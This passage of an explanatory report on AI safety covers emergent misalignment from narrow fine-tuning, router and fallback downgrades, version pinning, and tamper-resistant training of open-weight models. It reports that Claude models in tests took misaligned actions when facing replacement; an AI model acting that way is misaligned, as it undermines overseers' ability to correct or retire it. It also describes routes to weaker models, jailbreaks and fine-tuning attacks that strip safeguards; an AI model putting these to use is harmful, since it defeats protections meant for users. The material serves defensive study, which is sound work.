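Other replications have had less clear results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it far from universal among 12 open models. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both versions of the code. Training on the educational version led to slightly more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) than training on the insecure one (1.8% to 5.2%), the reverse of the original result. The effect occurs in some models, but its size depends on the model, the data and the questions.

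According to the persona hypothesis, training on code with unrequested security holes shifts a model towards malicious characters, because someone who writes such code is more likely to be malicious. The same code in a security course is not evidence of malice.

Taken literally, though, this explanation predicts more misalignment than was observed. Suppose the odds against a malicious character start at 10,000 to 1, and each insecure answer is twice as likely to come from it as from the Assistant. The odds then favour the malicious character after 14 examples, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384, and after 6,000 they are overwhelming. Yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time on the questions that showed the effect best. Other characters, such as a careless programmer, also fit the data and could take much of the probability. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version, in which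 fine-tuning only updates the probabilities of existing characters, is too strong.

### Persona features and re-alignment

Wang and colleagues looked for the malicious character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into many separate features. They trained it on activity from pretraining text, compared the features before and after fine-tuning, and tested about 1,000 of the 2.1 million by strengthening them one at a time. Of the ten that stood out, the strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others respond to sarcasm.

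Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The feature also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. It might serve as an early warning, because its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

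The damage was easy to reverse in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues retrained the version trained on insecure code, using secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was one ambiguous answer. These steps add up to 140 examples, though the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another. The same amount of training on correct health advice cut the rate to 0.5%. Some kinds of misbehavior in a broader test had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so some effects of the original training on insecure code remained.

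Such quick recoveries can be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment quickly, but differences in response length explained most of this effect. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. After Nadaf tried to repair a model by editing its weights, a prompt that supplied the right context restored its tendency to give misaligned answers. A model that rarely gives misaligned answers to ordinary questions may therefore still have the misaligned character.

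Prevention during training has had mixed results. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) describes Anthropic's preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. This reduces the pressure on the weights to shift in that direction. But Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which pushing a small model away from the bad persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, perhaps because the training compensated for the push.

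### Evidence for a character already there

If fine-tuning revives an old character, traces of it should exist before the fine-tuning starts. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature is such a trace. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for the text that activated these features most strongly, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The character may therefore come from such stories, although a feature can respond to them without having formed from them.

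Nadaf's main experiment gives more direct evidence. He gave Qwen2.5-14B identical replies, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded how its activations differed. This gave a small set of directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding them to the model without any fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

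The removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all, so it may have blocked the model's ability to represent any bad character. Nadaf took the directions from a finished assistant, so they could have come from pretraining or from later training. His result shows that the structure existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but not that the base model had it.

Misalignment can also appear without changing the weights. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 1% to 24% from 16 narrow examples in a prompt. This suggests that the bad behavior doesn't depend on something only fine-tuning could create.

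### Evidence for something new

Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had each model answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at the extremes of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. Each character also became less consistent when answering the same question. The original models scored lower on care and fairness when they played a toxic character, but scores stayed high in the versions trained on insecure code, so those versions did not simply match the toxic characters that the originals could play.

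Some of this damage comes from fine-tuning in general, since training on secure code also caused some. In internal measurements of Qwen3-235B, the different characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. However, this reduction was clearly larger than after secure-code training only in the last layers, and each condition had only one training run. The questionnaire results are better evidence of the damage than these internal measurements.

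In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Some of the models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems. If they had all adopted a single villain persona, they would presumably have described themselves consistently.

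*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects the persona explanation more broadly. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the closer a question was to the training data in the model's internal representation, the more malicious the answers became (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice). It found no general direction of misalignment that carried over between models. Nadaf found a nearly common direction, with a similarity of 0.90, but only among three fine-tuned versions of one model. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) also offers an explanation without personas, in which features for bad advice and harmful conduct lie close together inside a model, so training that strengthens one also strengthens those near it. Removing the training examples nearest to the toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%.

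### An old character in a new policy

Fine-tuning can produce a new policy without adding new characters, by changing how much weight the model gives to existing ones. Suppose that, on everyday questions, a base model gives 2% of its weight to malicious characters, the finished assistant gives them 0.01%, and a fine-tuned copy gives them 20%. If only those characters answer harmfully, the copy gives harmful answers ten times as often as the base model. The copy is therefore not a downgrade under the strict definition, which requires the whole policy to match an earlier or parallel one.

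Wang and colleagues found similar evidence using a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training. It initially scored 7% for misalignment because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary GPT-4o after the same fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment therefore involves more than the loss of safety training.

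The looser test is whether the new failures are mostly ones that an earlier model also had. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running this test. The misaligned models' scores usually differed significantly from the pretrained model's in both average and spread, though there were some signs of a positive correlation. The pretrained model's activity on a question also helped predict how the fine-tuned model would score on it. Pretraining seems to influence which questions a misaligned model fails on, but the model does not return to its pretrained behavior. "Emergent misalignment" is therefore a better name for this than "downgrade", which would be misleading.

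The term "downgrade" fits drift within a conversation slightly better, because the model can still play characters other than the Assistant and the shift is reversible. But many of those characters are harmless, so only some shifts make the policy less safe. A prompt that asks a model to act as an older version changes only the character the model plays and doesn't load older weights.

A finished model returns most clearly to base behaviour when it stops playing a character. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model might. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also continued unmarked text, but its safety training still held. When given the opening of dangerous instructions, it always changed the subject.

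## Old versions, routers and version pinning

When a product routes a request to another model, that model may be older or have weaker safeguards. Routing changes all the weights, whereas a persona shift leaves them unchanged. Routing is the closest AI equivalent of a protocol downgrade, because separate software chooses between modes that a tester can list and try one by one.

### How a product decides which model answers

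A model's name can refer to different weights at different times. API providers often offer both a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and an undated alias that they can point at a newer model. ChatGPT's menu works similarly. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 there, everyone who had selected "Latest" moved to it, while people who had explicitly chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. An alias can also refer to different models for different customers. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the model behind an alias used for cybersecurity work can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved for the developer.

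A router chooses a model separately for each request, usually to save money, since an easy question doesn't need an expensive model. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, adds that routing lets a company keep using older models that were expensive to train, rather than discard them, for questions whose answers rarely change. A router can therefore also keep old policies in use. Customers can sometimes influence the choice too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* describes a setting that lets a workplace administrator redirect the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model.

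A fallback model takes over when the first model is unavailable or declines a request, and sometimes when the user reaches a usage limit. For example, ChatGPT automatically moves subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking, a model from the previous generation, when they reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro.

Anthropic's API is stricter about when it switches models. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers a fallback, and only if the customer has asked for fallbacks. The customer gets an error if the first model is overloaded or fails, and the original refusal if the fallback model is overloaded. An attacker therefore can't force a switch just by making the first model fail, which is roughly how POODLE worked on browsers.

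But a customer can still write software that tries a cheaper or older model after any error, which puts the weakness in the customer's own code. Many would do so for a good reason, to keep a service running during an outage.

### The GPT-5 router

In August 2025, SecurityWeek reported that Adversa AI, an AI security vendor, claimed users could influence GPT-5's router so that an older, less safe model answered.

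OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) supports the first half of this claim better than the second. The router was designed to choose a model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and the user's wording, including an explicit request to think hard. But the card lists only GPT-5 models as options: a fast model, a reasoning model and a smaller version of each for users who had reached their limits. It presents these as successors to GPT-4o, o3 and other earlier models, not as a way to reach them. Outsiders could not easily check this, because a reply does not show which model wrote it.

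The GPT-5 models themselves differed in safety, so the router could choose a less safe model even if it could not reach older ones. OpenAI tested this by inserting known jailbreaks into harmful requests and having automated graders check the answers. The table gives the share of attempts that produced an unsafe answer.

| Type of request | GPT-5, reasoning | GPT-5, fast | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
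| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 3.9% |

The fast GPT-5 model failed at least six times as often as the reasoning model in every category, and about as often as GPT-4o. It also did worse than o3, a reasoning model of the previous generation. In these tests, the kind of model mattered more than its age. The exact ratios are unreliable where the better model failed only 0.1% of the time. Because the tests used known jailbreaks, they are also better for ranking the models than for estimating how often a new attack would work.

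A router's average failure rate understates the risk from users who can steer it. If a router sends half of all requests to each GPT-5 model, the average failure rate for non-violent crime is (0.5% + 6.6%)/2, or about 3.6%. For someone who can steer every request to the fast model, the rate is 6.6%. As with cipher suites, testers should therefore look at the weakest model a user can reach rather than the average.

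OpenAI designed the router to choose between the two models, so ordinary routing to the fast one was not a downgrade. It would become one if somebody manipulated the router's choice to get a less safe answer.

OpenAI has since cut back the router. In December 2025 it removed the feature for free users and those on its cheapest subscription, who got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a WIRED report that people had used ChatGPT less because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. By March 2026, users could turn on automatic switching in a menu that also offered GPT-5.2, GPT-5.0 and o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. On the current Plus and Pro plans, asking ChatGPT to think harder no longer changes the thinking level, though ChatGPT can still switch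 models for safety.

### Switching for safety

A router can also send a conversation to a model that handles it better. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing this for sensitive and emotional subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system chose a model for each message and that each switch was temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was responding to GPT-4o users who had noticed the change and objected to it.

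OpenAI at first routed conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. Soon after, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected automatic routing or a non-reasoning model, so that help arrived faster.

Two months later, OpenAI withdrew the router from free users, who lost this protection as well. OpenAI justified the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant did better on safety benchmarks, which may be right, but benchmark scores don't show whether the new default handled people in distress as well as the models that had previously received their messages. A product can lose a safeguard without any attack, as happened here when OpenAI, for commercial reasons, removed the feature that the safeguard depended on.

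For cybersecurity and biology, providers route requests from a more capable model to a less capable one. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, moved suspicious requests to GPT-5.2 and showed the user a notice. On the API, OpenAI instead returns an error and may suspend access.

Anthropic has several such fallbacks. Besides the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 5 for biology, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists one to Opus 4.8 for requests about attacking computer systems. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds fallbacks from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 for biology and from either model to Opus 4.8 for cyberattacks. Attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning get no fallback. These fallbacks give Anthropic a reason to keep older models running.

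The safeguard that Anthropic at first hid in Fable 5 apparently didn't switch models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 itself answered the flagged requests about AI development, but less usefully than it could have. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A notice naming the responding model would not have revealed the limit, because it would have correctly named Fable 5.

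Anthropic soon replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. According to a statement quoted by Willison, it originally hid the limit because people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. A notice that informs honest users also shows attackers which requests trigger the classifier. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that hiding the limit was the wrong choice. Secrecy only delays attackers, who can compare answers, and it leaves honest users with no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

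### Two updates that went wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update and returned to an older policy that was better than the new one. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

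The standard tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, so it went ahead. By Sunday, two days after completing the release, the company could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

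Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, had a failure closer to an accidental downgrade. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to software upstream of the bot introduced deprecated instructions, which the company had marked as out of use. The update was active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

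xAI then took instructions out one at a time to find the ones responsible. They told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, this led Grok to reinforce it. The cause, according to the statement in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), was independent of the underlying language model.

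By xAI's account, the failure involved both outdated instructions and outdated code, while the weights stayed the same. It is less clear that Grok returned to an earlier policy, because the old instructions may never have run with that version of the model, and an instruction that did little harm in one system can do a lot in another. The failure may therefore not meet the strict definition of a downgrade. Still, an update activated a component that the company no longer meant to use but had not removed, which is a familiar fault in network security. xAI deleted the code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new system prompt.

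### What a pin fixes

Version pinning means fixing the exact model version that an application uses, so that it cannot change unnoticed. A careful developer would do it roughly like this:

1. Choose a dated snapshot instead of an alias.
2. Test the application on that snapshot, including with requests it ought to refuse, and keep the results.
3. Name the snapshot in every request, and fix the application's own instructions, settings and fallback models too.
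4. Compare the model named in each response with the one requested, and raise an alarm if they differ.
5. Watch for the snapshot's retirement date, and repeat the tests on a replacement before moving.

The third step matters because a fallback can send a request to a model other than the pinned one. Anthropic's API lets developers name up to three fallback models, so they can restrict fallbacks to models with which the application has already passed its tests.

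The fourth step is harder when a reply arrives a few words at a time. If a classifier interrupts the original model halfway through, the first message from Anthropic's API has already named that model, and only a later marker names the one that finishes the reply. After a switch, the API may send the conversation's later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns carry no switch marker, because no model refused them, so software that looks only for the marker would record the wrong model. Each response still names the model that produced it.

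Pinning an application to a dated model snapshot preserves the behaviour its developer tested, because the weights stay the same. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, received the GPT-4o update of April 2025 whether they wanted it or not. Pinning also makes an unannounced swap easier to detect, because the developer can compare new results with a fixed set of earlier ones.

Pinning a model version does not keep constant everything that shapes an answer. A provider can change its filters without changing the model's name, as Anthropic did when it updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. Grok's failure came from instructions added upstream of the model, so pinning the model alone would not have prevented it. Developers who want a stable system have to test the whole system regularly, even if nothing they control has changed.

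The main drawback of pinning is that the application misses later safety corrections. If the provider discovers a jailbreak and trains the next snapshot to resist it, an application pinned to the old snapshot stays vulnerable until its developer updates the pin. Some developers will delay the update because each one requires more testing.

Version pinning also creates a risk for other people. A provider that promises stable snapshots has to keep them running, and usually any customer can request them, not only those who depend on them. According to OpenAI's retirement schedule, the GPT-4o snapshot of August 6, 2024, will remain on the standard API until January 14, 2027, more than 29 months after its date. If an old snapshot has a weakness, keeping it available for one company's bookkeeping software also keeps it available to attackers.

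### Pins and minimum versions

A pin to version p accepts a reply only if the version that answers, v, equals p. A minimum version m accepts any reply with v ≥ m, so it blocks versions older than m but, unlike a pin, allows newer ones.

| Event | Pin to one version | Minimum version |
|---|---|---|
| The provider fixes a flaw in a new version | The application keeps the flaw until its developer moves the pin | The application can take the fix at once; raising the minimum blocks a return to the flaw |
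| A new version behaves worse | The application keeps the version its developer tested | The application may accept the worse version |
| An attacker tries to substitute an older version | The pin blocks it | The minimum blocks it if the version is below m |
| The provider retires the version in use | Requests fail until the developer moves the pin | The application can move to a newer version |

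Verified boot on phones enforces a minimum version number, which works because the manufacturer raises it only after fixing a serious flaw. With language models, a higher number means only that a version is newer. If OpenAI had set the minimum at the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the rule would have prevented it from rolling back that sycophantic version. A single number also could not have ranked the two versions in the JevBreak tests, since each resisted attacks that worked on the other.

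An approved list with expiry dates would suit models better. Each entry would name a snapshot, the uses it has been tested for and the date by which it must be retested. A request for any other version would fail. Like a pin, the list would protect against untested updates, but its expiry dates would also force developers to look at corrections they would otherwise put off. The disadvantage is that someone has to run the tests and decide which failures are acceptable.

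Anthropic's API already has one such list. For each model, the API publishes which other models a customer may name as fallbacks, and it rejects requests that name any others. The list covers only fallbacks, so a customer can still request an older model directly for as long as Anthropic serves it.

A developer's pin protects that developer's own users, but it doesn't stop someone who wants the weakest model available, because that person won't use a pin. Only the provider can set a minimum that applies to everyone, and on a hosted service it does this mostly by shutting down old models.

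### Checking which model answered

The model name in a response is only what the provider reports, but it is enough for developers and evaluators to detect a visible fallback. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the institute's testing tool Inspect, explains that the tool records which model produced each answer when fallbacks are on. Without that record, a test of Fable 5's safety could measure Opus 4.8's safety instead on the riskiest requests.

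Asking the chatbot which model is active is less reliable. Turley wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT would tell users this if they asked. But a model can name itself correctly only if its training or hidden instructions supply the name, and a different model can give the same answer. Stronger evidence has to come from the weights, the hardware or a large number of replies.

Developers can sign a model's weights so that users can detect tampering between the developer and the user, for example on a download site. The developer calculates a hash of each weight file and signs it with a private key. Someone who downloads the model recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If even one weight has been changed, the check fails. A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe or current, and an old release keeps its valid signature, as old phone software does.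 Users of a hosted model can't do this check because they don't have the weight files.

Hardware attestation could extend the check to hosted models. Some processors can run software in a protected area and hash what they load there. When a user connects, the processor signs a statement containing the hash of the software and, if the provider has set this up, the hash of the weights. The signing key comes from the chip's manufacturer. The user's software compares the hashes with published values and goes ahead only if they match.

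Attestation could authenticate the choice of model much as a TLS signature authenticates the choice of cipher suite. But the provider has to publish the expected hashes, and the attested software has to include the router and any fallback, or the proof covers only one of the models that might answer. Users must also trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has extracted its keys. Even a perfect proof shows only which weights and code ran, so it would not reveal whether the provider had switched off a filter elsewhere in the service.

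Without help from the provider, a user can compare outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a problem of comparing two samples: one from the API and one from a trusted copy of the model. Their best tests used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are replies from the trusted copy, y and y′ are replies from the API, k measures how similar two replies are, and E is an average. If the two sources behave identically, replies are as similar across the sources as within them, and MMD² is zero. Suppose the trusted copy answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, the API is evenly split, and k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Then MMD² = 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. The tester works out how often chance alone would produce a gap that large in samples of the same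 size.

Using a simple measure of similarity and an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected a range of changes to the models with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed statistically from those from Meta's published weights. The test doesn't identify the cause. Compression to save money, a watermark or different software can also change the replies, so the result doesn't show that eleven companies had cheated or served a less safe model.

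The method is less able to detect occasional swaps. If the API in the example uses the other model for only one request in ten, the gap between the two sets of probabilities shrinks to a tenth. Because MMD² squares that gap, it falls from 0.18 to 0.0018. Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests relying only on text were weak at detecting subtle compression and the substitution of another model for a random share of requests. The probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens gave stronger evidence, but many APIs don't reveal them.

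Closed models are harder to check because outsiders have no trusted copy to compare with. They can save a set of replies and compare them with later ones to detect a change, but the saved replies might themselves have come from the wrong model.

All these checks help an honest user who wants the intended model. To catch a user who manipulates a router, the provider has to log the router's choices and look for harmful requests that it sent to a weaker model than usual.

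### Whether to retire old models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their rules for retiring models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It gave only three months' notice for the remaining snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Fine-tuned versions are retired along with their base model, including any whose safeguards a customer had weakened.

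According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a Claude model. Requests to a retired model fail. This is safer than silently redirecting them to a replacement, because the customer finds out immediately and can test replacements before choosing one. OpenAI's standard API also rejects requests for a model that has been shut down, but some developers may be able to keep using the model through dedicated capacity.

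The security argument for retiring old models is the same one that led the IETF to ban old versions of TLS. Somebody can request any model still in service, and the provider has to keep testing it and maintaining the filters around it. Cost is another reason to retire models. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's statement that the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in line with the number of models.

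Retiring old models also has drawbacks. Reproducing a published result requires the model that produced it, and so does measuring whether a successor is safer. Much of the evidence on downgrades comes from comparing a model with its earlier versions. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retirement, along with losses for users who value a particular model and possible risks to safety and model welfare.

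Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that in some tests, Claude models were inclined to take misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. If this also happens outside tests, a policy of deleting old models could encourage the misaligned behaviour it is meant to prevent. The evidence so far comes from constructed situations, so it is a reason to study how companies retire models, but not yet a strong reason to keep old ones running.

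Users' attachment to old models has had more effect in practice. When GPT-5 replaced earlier models in ChatGPT in August 2025, people complained of losing what they had treated as a therapist, a friend or a romantic partner, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that the company was withdrawing the undated chatgpt-4o-latest from its API, which followed a separate timetable, while leaving other versions of GPT-4o available. A provider that removes an old model for security reasons may therefore face pressure from the people who use it most, and their distress matters even if the replacement is safer.

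A company can resolve part of the dispute by keeping a model's weights without continuing to serve the model. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first Anthropic model to go through the full retirement process, which includes a structured interview with the model about its retirement. Nobody can send requests to weights in storage, though someone could still steal them.

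Stored weights also let a company bring back a retired model or give approved researchers access to it, which would meet most of the scientific need. Stored weights alone don't help users who want to keep talking to the old model. For them, a provider could serve it behind up-to-date filters and only in its own app, where the provider controls the instructions and the account. Anthropic has said it is exploring whether to keep selected models available. Each model it keeps is another policy to test, so the case for keeping a model is strongest when it did well on current safety tests.

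None of this works for weights that people have already downloaded, or for altered copies others have made from them. An organisation can enforce an approved list only on machines that its own administrators control.

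## Training that resists tampering

A developer that publishes a model's weights can then rely only on the safeguards built into them. Tamper resistance is how well these safeguards survive changes to the weights or to the model's internal activity, whether deliberate or accidental.

No open-weight model can resist every change, and an attacker with enough money could ignore its safeguards and train a new model from scratch. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes an attacker who will not spend a significant share of what pretraining cost. Tamper resistance is best understood as a measure of how much an attacker must spend to remove the safeguards, so a claim about it needs a stated budget. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares such claims to the ratings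 of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

Let θ be the protected model and B the attacker's budget. Let h measure how harmful a model's answers are, and u how useful the model is. The most damage an attacker can do is then

H(B) = max h(a(θ)), over all changes a that cost at most B and leave u(a(θ)) ≥ 0.9 · u(θ).

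A low H(B) means that the model resists tampering within that budget well. The condition on u excludes changes that make a model comply with any request but damage it too much to help. The 10% allowance comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of these defences so far. The developer must also keep the protected model nearly as useful as the unprotected one. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting a model with noise would make it very resistant to tampering, but also useless.

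Testers cannot try every possible change, so they can only show that H(B) is at least as high as the worst result they found.

### Simulating attacks during training

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. It starts by adding an ordinary safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text, and then repeats a cycle several hundred times:

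1. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to bring back what the safeguard suppressed.
2. In the outer loop, the method checks how well the attacked copy predicts hazardous text and works out which change to the weights would make those predictions less certain.
3. It applies that change to the original model, together with a second change that protects the model's ordinary abilities.
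4. It discards the copy and begins again with a new simulated attack.

The method balances two goals by minimising

λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ),

where E is an average over the simulated attacks. L₁ is high if the attacked copy still makes confident predictions about hazardous text. L₂ is high if the model, before any attack, has become worse at ordinary text or processes it differently. In the biosecurity experiments λ₁ was 4 and λ₂ was 1, so the method would accept a change that lowered the first average by 0.1 even if it raised L₂ by almost 0.4. Some loss of usefulness is therefore to be expected.

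Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless itself. Random guessing scores 25%. They used up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | Unprotected model | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | General knowledge, unprotected | General knowledge, TAR |
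|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

RMU, an older unlearning method, also lowered the biosecurity score to 31.2%, but the attacks raised it back up to 64.9%. By this measure TAR was a large advance, though it lowered general knowledge by about 11 percentage points. The published paper claims that TAR resists hundreds of fine-tuning steps, although Qi and colleagues quote an earlier claim of 5,000.

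TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked on 63.9% of harmful requests to the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The TAR model also scored lower than the ordinary model on a conversation test, 6.3 to 8.1.

### Disrupting internal representations

Other methods target the internal activity that harmful requests produce. RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model so that this activity looks like random noise at every layer. According to Qi and colleagues, its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

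O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a related method called circuit breaking. It adds low-rank corrections to several layers and trains them to leave the model's activity for harmless text as it was and to turn its activity for harmful text at right angles to the original direction. In a simplified example with two numbers instead of the thousands in a real model, a harmful request that originally produced the activity (3, 4) might now produce (−4, 3). These are at right angles because multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives −12 + 12 = 0. The aim is to scramble the model's processing of harmful text so thoroughly that later layers cannot use it.

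In Tamirisa and colleagues' comparison, circuit breaking lowered the conversation score only from 8.1 to 8.0. But after the five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked on the protected model 84.8% of the time, more often than on the model that had only been trained to refuse. Tamirisa and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking's suppression of hazardous biology.

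### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering works much earlier. If a model never learns a subject in pretraining, an attacker can't restore that knowledge through fine-tuning and has to teach it from the beginning.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data in two stages. A keyword search first passed every document that contained fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was 91.6% of the documents. A small classifier then identified which of the remaining documents were about biological threats. Together, the two stages used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, including a lot of harmless science.

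The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They attacked each by fine-tuning it on text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining. Training on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either. Filtering caused no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

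Teaching filtered models false information did not improve on filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixed the results into the last part of pretraining. The filtered models often scored higher on the hazardous questions afterwards, perhaps because the rewritten text still taught them enough biology to make better guesses.

Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for conduct. Two other groups had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to jailbreak. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned one group's models, filtering did not consistently help. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply almost anywhere. This would also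 explain why, in *Alignment Pretraining*, adding examples of good conduct worked but removing bad ones had no clear advantage.

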